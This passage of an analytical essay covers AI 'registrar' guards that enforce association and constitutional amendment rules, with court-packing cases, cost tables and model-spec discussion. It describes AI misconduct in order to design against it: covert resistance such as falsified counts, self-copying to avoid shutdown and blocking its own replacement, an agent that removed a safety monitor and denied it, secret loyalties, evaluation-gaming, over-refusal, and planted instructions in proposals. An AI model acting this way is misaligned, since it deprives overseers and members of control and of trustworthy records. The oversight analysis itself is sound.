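Governments gain control of a court by packing it (changing who sits on it) or curbing it (cutting its powers or budget). Landau and Dixon observe that some do both, first disabling a hostile court, then filling it with allies and using its prestige. Packing can be limited to choosing the panel for one case. In Nicaragua in 2009, allies of President Daniel Ortega tricked opposition judges into not attending and replaced them with substitutes, who helped produce a unanimous ruling in his favour.

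The definition is hard for a guard to apply because it requires both a harmful effect and bad intent. Honest judges can weaken democracy by mistake, because they feel bound by the text, or because they are avoiding a fight they expect to lose. Landau and Dixon also accept that relaxing a term limit does little harm in some countries, and that the effect may become clear only afterwards, but a registrar has to act before then. Tushnet (2021), reviewing a related book of theirs, finds some of their arguments "mistaken or overstated", though productive.

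They expect courts to protect democracy best where judges are already strong and independent and where parties or civil society help enforce the rulings. This is a problem for the third policy, because referral works best where an AI guard is least needed.

### What a referral procedure must settle

The charter should answer the following questions before any dispute begins, because afterwards each side will want the answers that help it win.

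The charter should send the dispute to whichever court had jurisdiction over it on the day the proposal became public. Otherwise an amendment could move challenges to a new court, as Pakistan's did in 2025. The charter should also say what happens if the court declines the case. A ruling that the law puts no limit on amendments answers the question, so the registrar can then act, but a dismissal because the wrong person filed the case leaves the question open.

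**Who may file?** An AI usually can't bring a lawsuit, and it still couldn't under a proposal O'Keefe and colleagues discuss, which would give AI agents legal duties but no rights. The charter therefore needs a human officer who must file whenever the registrar reports a meta-amendment, and it should let any ten members file if the officer refuses. Automatic filing, as in Colombia, is safer than relying on someone to object, but it would be wasteful for ordinary amendments.

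The old rule should stay in force until the court rules, because the damage from acting too early is harder to undo than the damage from waiting. If the association applied a threshold of 60 during the case, the bloc could fill the board and rewrite the rest of the charter before the judges ruled. The old rule must also govern the case, so that nobody can end a pending challenge by amendment, as Mexico's government tried to do. The charter can require opponents to file within, say, 30 days of the vote, to stop them from using lawsuits merely to delay.

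If a court's silence counts as approval, a government can push a change through by leaving the court without enough judges to sit. If silence counts as refusal, anyone who can stall the case can block the change. For a state, treating silence as refusal is usually less risky, because the government has more ways to paralyse a court than its opponents do. The association can't wait indefinitely, so after six months its question should go to a substitute body instead of lapsing.

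A court can also vote without reaching the majority it needs. In *Supermajorities in Constitutional Courts*, Rivera León (2024) distinguishes rules that require extra votes only to strike down a law from rules that require them for any decision. If only striking down a law requires extra votes, the law stands when the court falls short, as it did in Mexico in 2024, when the judges were one vote short. If every decision requires them, the court may have decided nothing, and the registrar should treat the result as silence. Rivera León describes Poland's 2015 supermajority rule as a weapon against an independent court, so the charter should also specify that the majority required when the case began applies throughout.

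When two courts conflict and one can overrule the other, the registrar follows the higher one. The rank of international courts is less clear. DPLF's *Sala Constitucional de El Salvador allana el camino para que presidente Bukele* (2021) pointed out that El Salvador's re-election ruling contradicted a recent decision of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. A registrar can refuse because of such a conflict only if its instructions already specify which international decisions count. If neither court outranks the other, the old rule should stay in force until they agree or a body named in the charter chooses between them.

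**What if the judges change during the case?** The best rule is to let the judges who began a case finish it, with a time limit for those who retire, such as Israel's three months. Ordinary retirements would then need no special treatment. Mass removal of judges would, because the people who want a particular ruling may be choosing the replacements.

### Following the last court composed under the old rules

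One proposal for that situation is for the guard to obey the last court composed under the old rules and ignore its replacement. This works well when an amendment creates the new court. In Pakistan, the guard would keep taking questions to the Supreme Court, because the Federal Constitutional Court exists only under the amendment in dispute.

In El Salvador, the proposal seems to point to the five judges removed in May 2021. If their removal was valid, though, their replacements were also a court composed under the old rules, because the rules for choosing judges had not changed. The Assembly already had the power to remove judges by a two-thirds vote, and it had the votes. The dispute was about whether it could do so without a hearing or a proper reason. The guard could rely on the removed judges' ruling of 1 May only by accepting their decision in their own case, so it would have to decide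 for itself whether they were still judges.

In Poland in 2015, the outgoing parliament elected five judges to the constitutional court, and the new ruling party refused to seat any of them and elected five of its own. The court held that three of the original five had valid appointments. A guard that backed either full group of five would have been wrong about some seats. Landau and Dixon describe how the government later took the question back to the court, which by then included judges whose own appointments were in dispute, and obtained a ruling that recognised the judges it had chosen.

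Another problem arises when the judges' terms end. Judges in El Salvador serve for nine years. The Assembly had elected one of the removed judges in 2014 and the other four in 2018, so the last of their terms would end in 2027. After that, the guard would be loyal to a court with no members. And if reformers later won power and replaced judges whom an autocrat had installed, the guard could end up defending the autocrat's judges, because they could by then be the last court composed under the old rules.

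The most serious objection is that an AI would be choosing a country's highest court. An AI guard that controls public accounts or the electoral register could enforce its choice, and whoever trained or updated it could influence that choice. Members adopted referral to keep such judgements with people.

A narrower rule reduces the discretion. The charter could say that if more than a third of the judges leave before their terms end while a case is pending, and a party to the case chooses their successors, the registrar keeps the old rule and sends the question to a substitute body. The registrar can check these conditions in public records without declaring either court genuine. But the effect would not be neutral. In El Salvador, keeping the old rule would have meant refusing Bukele's candidacy, much as if the guard had sided with the removed judges. El Salvador also had no substitute body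 that both sides accepted. A private association can usually agree on one in advance much more easily than a country can.

### Arbitration or a panel chosen by lot

Ordinary courts can hear some disputes about an association's rules, but a lawsuit may cost more than the association can afford. Many groups, including online ones with members in several countries, have no court with clear jurisdiction over them. These groups can name a private arbitrator in the charter or choose a panel by lot.

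Arbitrators can interpret a contract or charter, hear evidence and give written reasons, and courts in many countries will enforce their decisions. The weak point is appointment, because if the board chooses the arbitrator, a bloc that controls the board can choose who decides its own case. An outside institution should therefore appoint the arbitrator, and the association should set aside money for the fee before any dispute, since the board could otherwise refuse to pay.

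A panel chosen by lot is cheaper, and nobody can bribe its members in advance because nobody knows who they will be. But a bloc that makes up most of the membership will probably hold most of the panel's seats too. If nine people are drawn from 100 members, a bloc of 60 has about a 74 per cent chance of holding at least five seats. Requiring seven of the nine votes for approval lowers the bloc's chance of holding enough seats to about 22 per cent.

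The higher requirement would not obstruct the rescue. Only two of the 78 active members oppose the rescue, so any nine active members must include at least seven supporters. In the takeover, however, 16 members outside the bloc also voted for the lower threshold. If they still favoured it after the hearing, the chance of approval would rise to about 63 per cent. The panel therefore helps only if those 16 members learn at the hearing what 60 votes would allow.

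An outside arbitrator is better for deciding what the charter means. A panel is more useful for questions that members can judge themselves, such as whether the notice described the change fairly. If the association used a panel for everything, it would mostly be repeating the same vote with fewer people.

### Predicting a ruling instead of waiting for it

If an AI could predict the court's decision, waiting for it might seem unnecessary. O'Keefe and colleagues treat predicting judgments as a crucial skill for AI agents that follow the law, because asking a human lawyer about every legal question would make the agents much less useful.

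AI has improved quickly at legal work. GPT-5 reportedly scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Newer models have since replaced all three. In one study, language models judged what counts as reasonable care much as human jurors did. Like the jurors, they gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost. A similar skill might help a registrar estimate whether a court would find a notice period reasonable.

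None of this measures how well an AI can forecast a ruling on a meta-amendment. Such cases are rare, and the law differs between countries. Published opinions often leave out part of the reasoning behind them, and a model may have seen a test's answers during training. Botero (2010), in *Flash Report*, recalls great uncertainty before the Colombian ruling, although the result later seemed obvious. In Israel, a forecaster would have needed to know whether two retired judges would finish in time.

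The rulings that are easiest to predict may deserve the least trust. After May 2021, most people could have guessed how El Salvador's new judges would rule on re-election. An AI guard that acted on an accurate forecast of that ruling would have helped Bukele before the judges gave their reasons.

Applying an existing ruling is different from predicting a new one. El Salvador's court held in 2017 that an amendment's first vote must come before the election. A registrar could have applied that rule to the April 2024 vote without guessing what the judges then in office wanted.

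A forecast can also help decide which cases need a court. Suppose 1,000 associations each propose a change, 100 of the changes are unlawful, and the AI predicts the court's view correctly 95 per cent of the time for both lawful and unlawful changes. It would mark 140 as unlawful, including 45 lawful ones. If the registrars refused all 140, nearly a third of the refusals would be mistakes. If they referred all 140 to a court, judges could correct the AI's 45 errors, and the other 860 associations would avoid a lawsuit.

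Five unlawful changes would still get through, and that number would grow if people learned to draft proposals that fool the AI. The registrar should therefore refer to a court any change that would greatly reduce the number of people needed to amend the charter, however confident it is in its forecast. It can also publish its forecast before members vote, which gives the proposers time to repair a defect. But it should not permanently refuse a change based on a forecast alone, because members would then have no ruling to appeal or judge to question.

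## Choosing the guard's response and limiting its power

An AI registrar may doubt a meta-amendment because of a forecast, because members dispute the roll, or because the answer to one of the five questions is yes. The registrar can respond in milder ways than blocking the change. The charter should state which response goes with which doubt, so that members know in advance what will happen.

### Five responses, from mildest to strongest

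1. Carry out. This fits a change that has passed every procedural check and both threshold tests, with a no to all five questions. An increase in the quorum from 90 to 91 would usually qualify.

2. Carry out and publish a warning. This fits a valid change whose effect members could easily overlook but could still reverse. If members cut the quorum from 90 to 60, the registrar adopts the change and tells everyone that 45 votes may now be enough to amend the charter.

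3. Delay. This fits a doubt that time will settle, such as whether the official gazette has really appeared. It also fits a cut in the threshold, because it gives 26 members the chance to cancel the cut.

4. Refer. This fits a dispute about what the charter means. It also fits an amendment that ends review of itself or changes who does the reviewing.

5. Decline to act. This fits a failure that anyone can confirm, such as 74 votes when the charter requires 75. It also fits a change that a court has finally ruled unlawful.

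The registrar should choose the mildest response that deals with the doubt, and it can combine responses. For a cut from 75 votes to 60, it could warn members before they vote, start the six-month period in which 26 of them can cancel the cut, and send any legal dispute to a court during that time.

A warning should give facts that are true whatever the proposers intend. For example, "Any 60 members will be able to amend the charter" is true whether the proposal comes from a bloc seeking control or from active members trying to rescue the association. "This may be a takeover" would be unfair to the rescuers, and members would stop reading such warnings after a few false alarms.

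Every delay needs an end date, because an open-ended delay is a refusal without reasons.

How much a refusal matters depends on what the guard controls. If the AI only keeps the official text and refuses to record an amendment, a human secretary can still record it. But if the AI holds the only keys to the bank account, its refusal is a veto. An association that uses an AI key-holder therefore needs a second way to carry out a change, such as allowing two officers to act together on a court's order.

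### Why the guard should stop at open refusal

In an open refusal, the registrar says it will not act, explains why and carries on with its other work. It could go further and resist by losing a proposal, misreporting a count, locking officers out of the accounts or copying itself to another server to avoid being switched off. A designer should prohibit all of these further forms of resistance, even when the capture is real.

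The registrar should refuse openly because it will often be wrong, and members can't challenge a refusal they don't know about. Its main job is also to keep a record that both sides trust. If it would falsify one count for a good cause, nobody could rely on the others. And officers could not tell a registrar that was secretly resisting them to protect the charter from one that was faulty or controlled by an attacker.

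*Law-Following AI* (2025), an earlier article by O'Keefe and co-authors, compares an AI agent to a knife that can detect when someone is about to use it for murder. If the knife could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to. This comparison supports an AI refusing to help, but not acting against the person using it.

OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, a public document about how its GPT models should behave. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the October 2026 revision requires GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown. GPT should report its disagreements and any sign that someone has compromised the oversight, and it may not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. A registrar built on GPT could therefore object to new instructions but should not sabotage them.

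There is a serious argument for letting the guard do more than refuse openly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that democracies depend partly on officials and soldiers who refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. In South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. A guard limited to open refusal can't secretly delay carrying out an order, and a government can replace software more easily than it can replace thousands of officials.

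However, officials who deliberately work slowly usually decide to do so separately. If many agencies used the same AI model, one mistaken judgement could slow them all at once. A charter can also provide for delay openly, which gives an association most of the benefit of covert delay without the deception. Open delay works less well in a state whose government already controls the courts, where an open refusal may do little more than make the takeover visible.

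### An illustrative calculation

A designer can compare the responses by estimating how often each one goes wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. The inputs below are invented, so the results show only how the choice of response depends on the inputs.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 meta-amendments are captures, and that a test catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 950. It would flag 45 captures and 95 harmless changes, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32 per cent, would be right.

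Suppose also that letting a capture through costs 100, refusing a harmless change costs 20, and a delay costs 1. If p is the chance that a flagged change is a capture, the average cost of each response to a flag is:

- carry out: 100p
- decline: 20(1 − p)
- refer to a body that is right 90 per cent of the time: 1 + 0.1 × [100p + 20(1 − p)]

With p = 45/140, these give the first column of the table. The second column shows the results if the loss from refusing a harmless change is 50.

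| Response to a flagged change | Wrong refusal costs 20 | Wrong refusal costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Decline | 13.6 | 33.9 |
| Refer, if the body is right 90 per cent of the time | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Refer, if the body approves everything | 33.1 | 33.1 |

In the first column, declining a flagged change is better than carrying it out, even though two-thirds of the flags are wrong, because a missed capture is five times as bad as a wrong refusal. In the second column, declining is slightly worse. An association with falling turnout may be closer to the second column, since a wrong refusal could leave it unable to repair its amendment rule.

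Referral leads to by far the smallest losses if the body is good at its job. With the first set of losses, it remains better than declining as long as the body is right more than about 73 per cent of the time. But if the body approves everything, referral is the worst response, because it adds a delay and stops nothing. A designer may not know which kind of body the association will have in ten years. If the chance that it will approve everything is above about 29 per cent, declining leads to smaller losses on average than referring.

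A warning takes almost no effort to publish, but it helps only if members act on it. With the first set of costs, warnings would have to lead members to stop or reverse about 58 per cent of flagged captures to do as well as declining, and about 83 per cent to do as well as a reliable court.

The table uses the same inputs to compare the four policies roughly. It gives each policy's total loss over all 1,000 meta-amendments, counting each wrong refusal as 20. The test for capture is listed twice, once for each response to a flag.

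| Policy | If the body is right 90 per cent of the time | If the body approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Decline every meta-amendment | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Carry out every valid one | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Refer every one | 3,400 | 6,000 |
| Test, and decline those flagged | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Test, and refer those flagged | 1,280 | 5,140 |

Referring every change leads to a greater loss than referring only flagged changes, mainly because the body would wrongly reject some harmless changes that the test didn't flag. Only five of the 860 unflagged changes are captures. The average loss is 0.6 from carrying out an unflagged change and 3.0 from referring it.

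These rankings would change if captures were rarer. If only five of the 1,000 meta-amendments were captures, about 4 per cent of flagged changes would be captures. The average loss would then be 19.1 for declining a flagged change, 4.3 for carrying it out, and 3.3 for referring it to a reliable body. A guard designed for a country with a history of takeovers could therefore do more harm than good in a club where takeovers are rare.

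The calculation also assumes that the body's mistakes are independent of the registrar's. If judges give weight to the registrar's flag, they will tend to repeat its errors, and referral will correct fewer of them. The body should therefore see the registrar's evidence but form a view before it learns the registrar's conclusion.

### Guards that obey the wrong person

The calculation assumes the guard is honest but sometimes makes mistakes. But an AI that can delay or block amendments is worth controlling. A bloc that controlled it might need fewer votes, because it could have the guard flag its opponents' proposals and let its own proceed.

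*Law-Following AI* uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to the person instructing them and treat the law only as a risk to weigh. Suppose the treasurer tells the registrar to record 74 votes as 75. A henchman would do it if nobody was likely to find out, whereas a law-following agent would refuse. The article argues most strongly for requiring agents to follow the law when they work in government. Officials who break the law may fear prosecution, but an AI has no such fear. It therefore proposes that developers show that an agent follows the law before it takes on high-stakes government work.

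This protects an amendment rule against illegal changes, but much less against lawful ones. If a bloc lawfully lowers the threshold to 60, a law-following registrar will enforce the new threshold as strictly as the old one. *Law-Following AI* lists among its open questions the broader problem that an AI that rigorously followed an autocracy's laws could become a tool of repression.

It is also unclear whose reading of the law the agent should follow. If it relied on its own judgement, it might act on conclusions that no court would accept. If it predicted what a court would decide, it would have no guide on rules that never reach a court. Its prediction would also have to exclude factors such as its own ability to bribe or intimidate a judge. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and the article leaves open whether Congress could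 require government AI to disregard them. The answer would matter a great deal if a president issued a self-serving interpretation of an amendment rule.

Following court rulings automatically would also give judges new power. If one judge could change the law for every AI agent in the country, a single eccentric or mistaken ruling would take effect everywhere, and people would have more reason to pressure that judge. The article suggests sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. A supplier whose registrars serve many associations could limit an arbitrator's power by applying each ruling only to the association that asked for it.

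Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that obedience to law is easier to build into an AI than obedience to moral values. An agent that follows the letter of the law may find a legal way to bring about what the law was meant to prevent. One that follows the law's spirit has to judge its purpose, which brings back the disputes about values that relying on law was supposed to avoid. The quorum cut from 90 to 60 illustrates the difficulty, since it complies with the letter of the three-quarters requirement.

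A guard may also be loyal to someone its users don't know about. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. It distinguishes systems that openly obey one leader from systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else. The report says the greatest risk of secret loyalties is likely to come from senior people at AI companies, who could direct existing systems to build the loyalty into later ones. It recommends letting outside auditors see a model's internal workings and training data, because a disloyal system could pass ordinary tests.

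It also recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces build such systems with AI from several independent developers. An association can apply the same idea cheaply by requiring two AI systems from different suppliers and one human officer to approve any release of the keys.

Some misuse of an AI is visible only across many separate uses, so Forethought also wants companies to keep logs and review them later. An AI registrar needs such a record anyway to apply the fixed-baseline test.

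Neither of Forethought's publications settles what an AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, as El Salvador's two sets of judges did in 2021. The 2025 report calls this unclear. The article on government AI suggests a minimum rule that government systems may not help undermine the constitutional order, but acknowledges that it would be hard to tell when someone was undermining it. The article also warns that models may refuse too often.

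Its proposals for oversight are easier to apply. Government agencies would keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and treat them as official records, and software would automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to a court or a legislative committee. Such a report is a warning to someone with the power to act, so it gives the AI little power of its own. A false alarm takes up some of an official's time but doesn't block anything.

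Refusing too often also creates a political risk. The 2025 report observes that overly cautious rules get in the way of useful work, which makes it easier for people who want power to remove them. In the invented example, the test flagged 95 harmless changes, which would give a bloc a popular reason to switch the guard off.

### Who controls the guard's instructions

If one person can rewrite the registrar's instructions, that person can in effect amend the charter alone, for instance by telling the registrar to treat 60 votes as 75. The before-and-after comparison should therefore list that person as a sufficient group of one.

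With a commercial AI model, several parties may have this power. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In the association, the company that supplies the registrar would be the developer and the members would be users. The October 2025 version of the Spec gave a developer's instructions priority over a user's (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged a year later. A unanimous vote of the members would therefore bind the registrar only if the supplier had included the charter in the registrar's instructions.

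The hierarchy does protect against one trick, writing commands to the registrar into a proposal. Under the 2025 version, quoted text and documents had no authority unless a higher instruction granted it. If the supplier's software passes each proposal to the registrar as quoted text, a sentence such as "the registrar must approve this" should have no effect.

Another rule in that version, which required the model to do nothing when two of its highest-level rules conflicted, would suit a guard less well. Inaction is cautious for most tasks, but a registrar that does nothing leaves the old amendment rule in force, which is what opponents of the change want.

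OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the October 2026 version responds to models taking more consequential actions, including in situations their instructions do not address. The new version organises the guidance around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which means GPT should work out what people want instead of following their words literally. For a charter, it is unclear whose intent counts, since the founders who chose 75 votes and the 76 members who voted for 60 may have wanted different things.

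OpenAI's Spec anticipates part of this problem, warning in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may help people reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. An adviser built on GPT could explain to the 16 outsiders what a threshold of 60 would let the bloc do, but it could not count their votes as noes on the grounds that they would probably have changed their minds.

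Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. This limits their usefulness for a guard, because nearly all of its important cases are difficult. He also regrets that OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override.

At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That goal gives a guard a reason to accept human correction but does not settle which people should have control when they disagree about how to amend their rules.

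### When a change to the guard is a meta-amendment

A change to the registrar's instructions should count as a meta-amendment if it alters who can amend the charter or how long an amendment takes. Dropping the notice check and redefining "member" both qualify, and each should require the same vote as a change to the amendment rule. Rewording the registrar's emails doesn't qualify.

Model updates are harder to classify, because nobody can tell by inspecting a new version what it will do differently. Hernandez Delgado suggests that regulators could review an AI's compliance with the law again after any substantial retraining. An association can similarly run the new version on a fixed set of past and invented cases and compare its answers with the old version's. If the answers to a case differ, members should see both and decide which they want.

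Even if the new version decides 200 representative cases the same way as the old one, it might still decide up to about 1.5 per cent of cases differently, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the AI less to do. Ordinary software can count votes, check dates and apply both threshold tests, and its results won't change when the supplier retrains a model. The AI is needed mainly to read proposals and compare their effects.

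Requiring 75 votes for every correction would leave obvious faults in place for months. If the registrar starts counting abstentions as votes in favour, two officers should be able to suspend it at once, but suspending it should not let them carry out an amendment themselves. Stopping the guard can safely be much easier than redirecting it.

A board could abuse even the power to suspend the registrar. If it opposed a meta-amendment, it could suspend the registrar just before the amendment took effect and never lift the suspension. The charter could have an outside institution appoint a temporary registrar if a suspension lasts more than, say, 60 days.

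Someone might also change the registrar's instructions in secret. *Law-Following AI* suggests that Congress could void any official act by an AI agent deployed without first being shown to follow the law. A charter could similarly void anything the registrar does after an unauthorised change to its instructions. To make such changes easier to detect, the association can publish a digital fingerprint of the instructions, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a character. The fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty already in the model, because it covers only the written instructions.

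The registrar should not apply the capture test to proposals about itself. The test's fourth question is whether an amendment removes the body that would judge it, and the answer would be yes for any plan to replace the registrar. If the registrar acted on that answer, it could block its own replacement by a cheaper or better system. For these proposals, it should only count the votes, and an outside arbitrator should answer the test's five questions within a fixed time.

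### Who may overrule the guard

If nobody can overrule the registrar's refusals, the registrar has a veto even though members never elected it. A court with jurisdiction should always be able to overrule it. The board should not be able to do so alone, because a bloc may control the board.

Members also need a way to overrule the registrar without going to court. The charter could let them confirm a refused amendment by voting again after three months, using the highest amendment threshold in force during the past five years. If a bloc of 60 had recently lowered the threshold from 75 to 60, it would still need 75 votes to overrule the registrar, so it would have to persuade 15 members outside the bloc, who by then would have read the registrar's reasons.

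The route would usually work for honest members too. Suppose the registrar wrongly refused the rescue that 76 active members supported. If 2 per cent of voters drop out each year, there is about a 94 per cent chance that at least 75 of the 76 would still be voting three months later.

This arrangement lets a determined group of 75 capture the association despite the registrar's objections. That is a real drawback, but preventing it would mean letting software overrule three-quarters of the members. The registrar would still have ensured that the group acted openly, twice, and after a public explanation of the effects.

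### Evidence on whether AI guards would be reliable

Developers do not claim that their models always follow such rules. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and it used the same words about the 2026 version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before the new version appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An AI registrar should therefore be unable to alter the logs of its own actions, and people should check those logs instead of asking the registrar what it did.

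Hernandez Delgado cites work by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) showing that capable models can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to pass it. A model's written reasoning can also be deceptive, so reading it may not reveal the problem. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how a guard would behave if a real bloc tried to take over.

Hernandez Delgado warns of performative compliance, in which an agent obeys the law during evaluation but stops when oversight weakens. Her remedies include a benchmark to detect this change in behaviour, and continued monitoring and restrictions after deployment. In its new Spec, OpenAI addresses part of the problem by telling GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a test. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects matter at least as much.

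Using several AI guards reduces errors only if the guards do not all make the same ones. If three guards each miss 10 per cent of captures, a majority vote will miss 2.8 per cent when their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent when their errors are identical.

Guards with a common origin are likely to share errors. Forethought warns that military systems designed by one developer's AI may reuse the same techniques and software, so a few vulnerabilities could compromise most of them. Buying guards from different suppliers may not be enough, because two suppliers can build on the same underlying model. The association should check that its guards use different underlying models.

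Each guard should also reach its conclusion without seeing the others' work. A guard that reads another guard's answer first may repeat that guard's mistakes, just as judges might repeat the registrar's.

### Testing how models treat amendment rules

AI agents have already written and amended rules for themselves in experiments. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) placed six agents in simple games. In one, each agent could keep its tokens or put them into a shared pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally. Some groups started with a blank constitution and could amend it every ten turns by majority vote. Others had to follow a fixed constitution that an automated search had found in advance.

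In the original game, where the pool grew by half, the fixed constitution scored 0.472 on average, against 0.376 for the groups that wrote their own rules. The researchers then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter. The fixed rules still made agents contribute everything and punish those who didn't, although contributing now destroyed value. The groups that could amend their rules scored 0.536, against 0.477 for the fixed constitution.

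This modestly supports letting people revise a guard's instructions, since good rules became harmful when circumstances changed. However, in 30 runs across three games, the amending groups never proposed costly punishment, in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to penalise a rule-breaker. The search found and used it. This weakness in the groups matters for enforcement because agents that draft rules for a guard might similarly leave out the unpleasant parts. All the agents used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, so other models might behave differently.

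In Niranjani and colleagues' experiment, which was not designed to test meta-amendments, the agents adopted rules by majority vote throughout. The main comparisons do not cover attempts to change the majority requirement, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about whether a model would help a group weaken its amendment rule or notice when someone was trying to weaken it.

A designer could test the guard with pairs of cases. Both cases would contain the same proposal, such as cutting the votes needed for an amendment from 75 to 60, but only one would include evidence of a defective notice or a packed roll. The guard should respond differently to the two. In other pairs, it should respond the same way to both cases, for example when only the proposer's politics differ, or when one case adds flattery, a claimed emergency or a planted instruction. The designer should also include requests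 to change the guard's own instructions, and long series of small cuts over many sessions.

A model may recognise such cases as tests, so the next step would be a trial on real proposals, in which the AI would record what it would have done while a human registrar made the decisions. One association might see a meta-amendment only every few years, so a trial there would show very little. A supplier serving a thousand associations could collect enough cases to estimate how often the guard raises false alarms. Captures are much rarer, so estimating how many the guard misses would take far longer.
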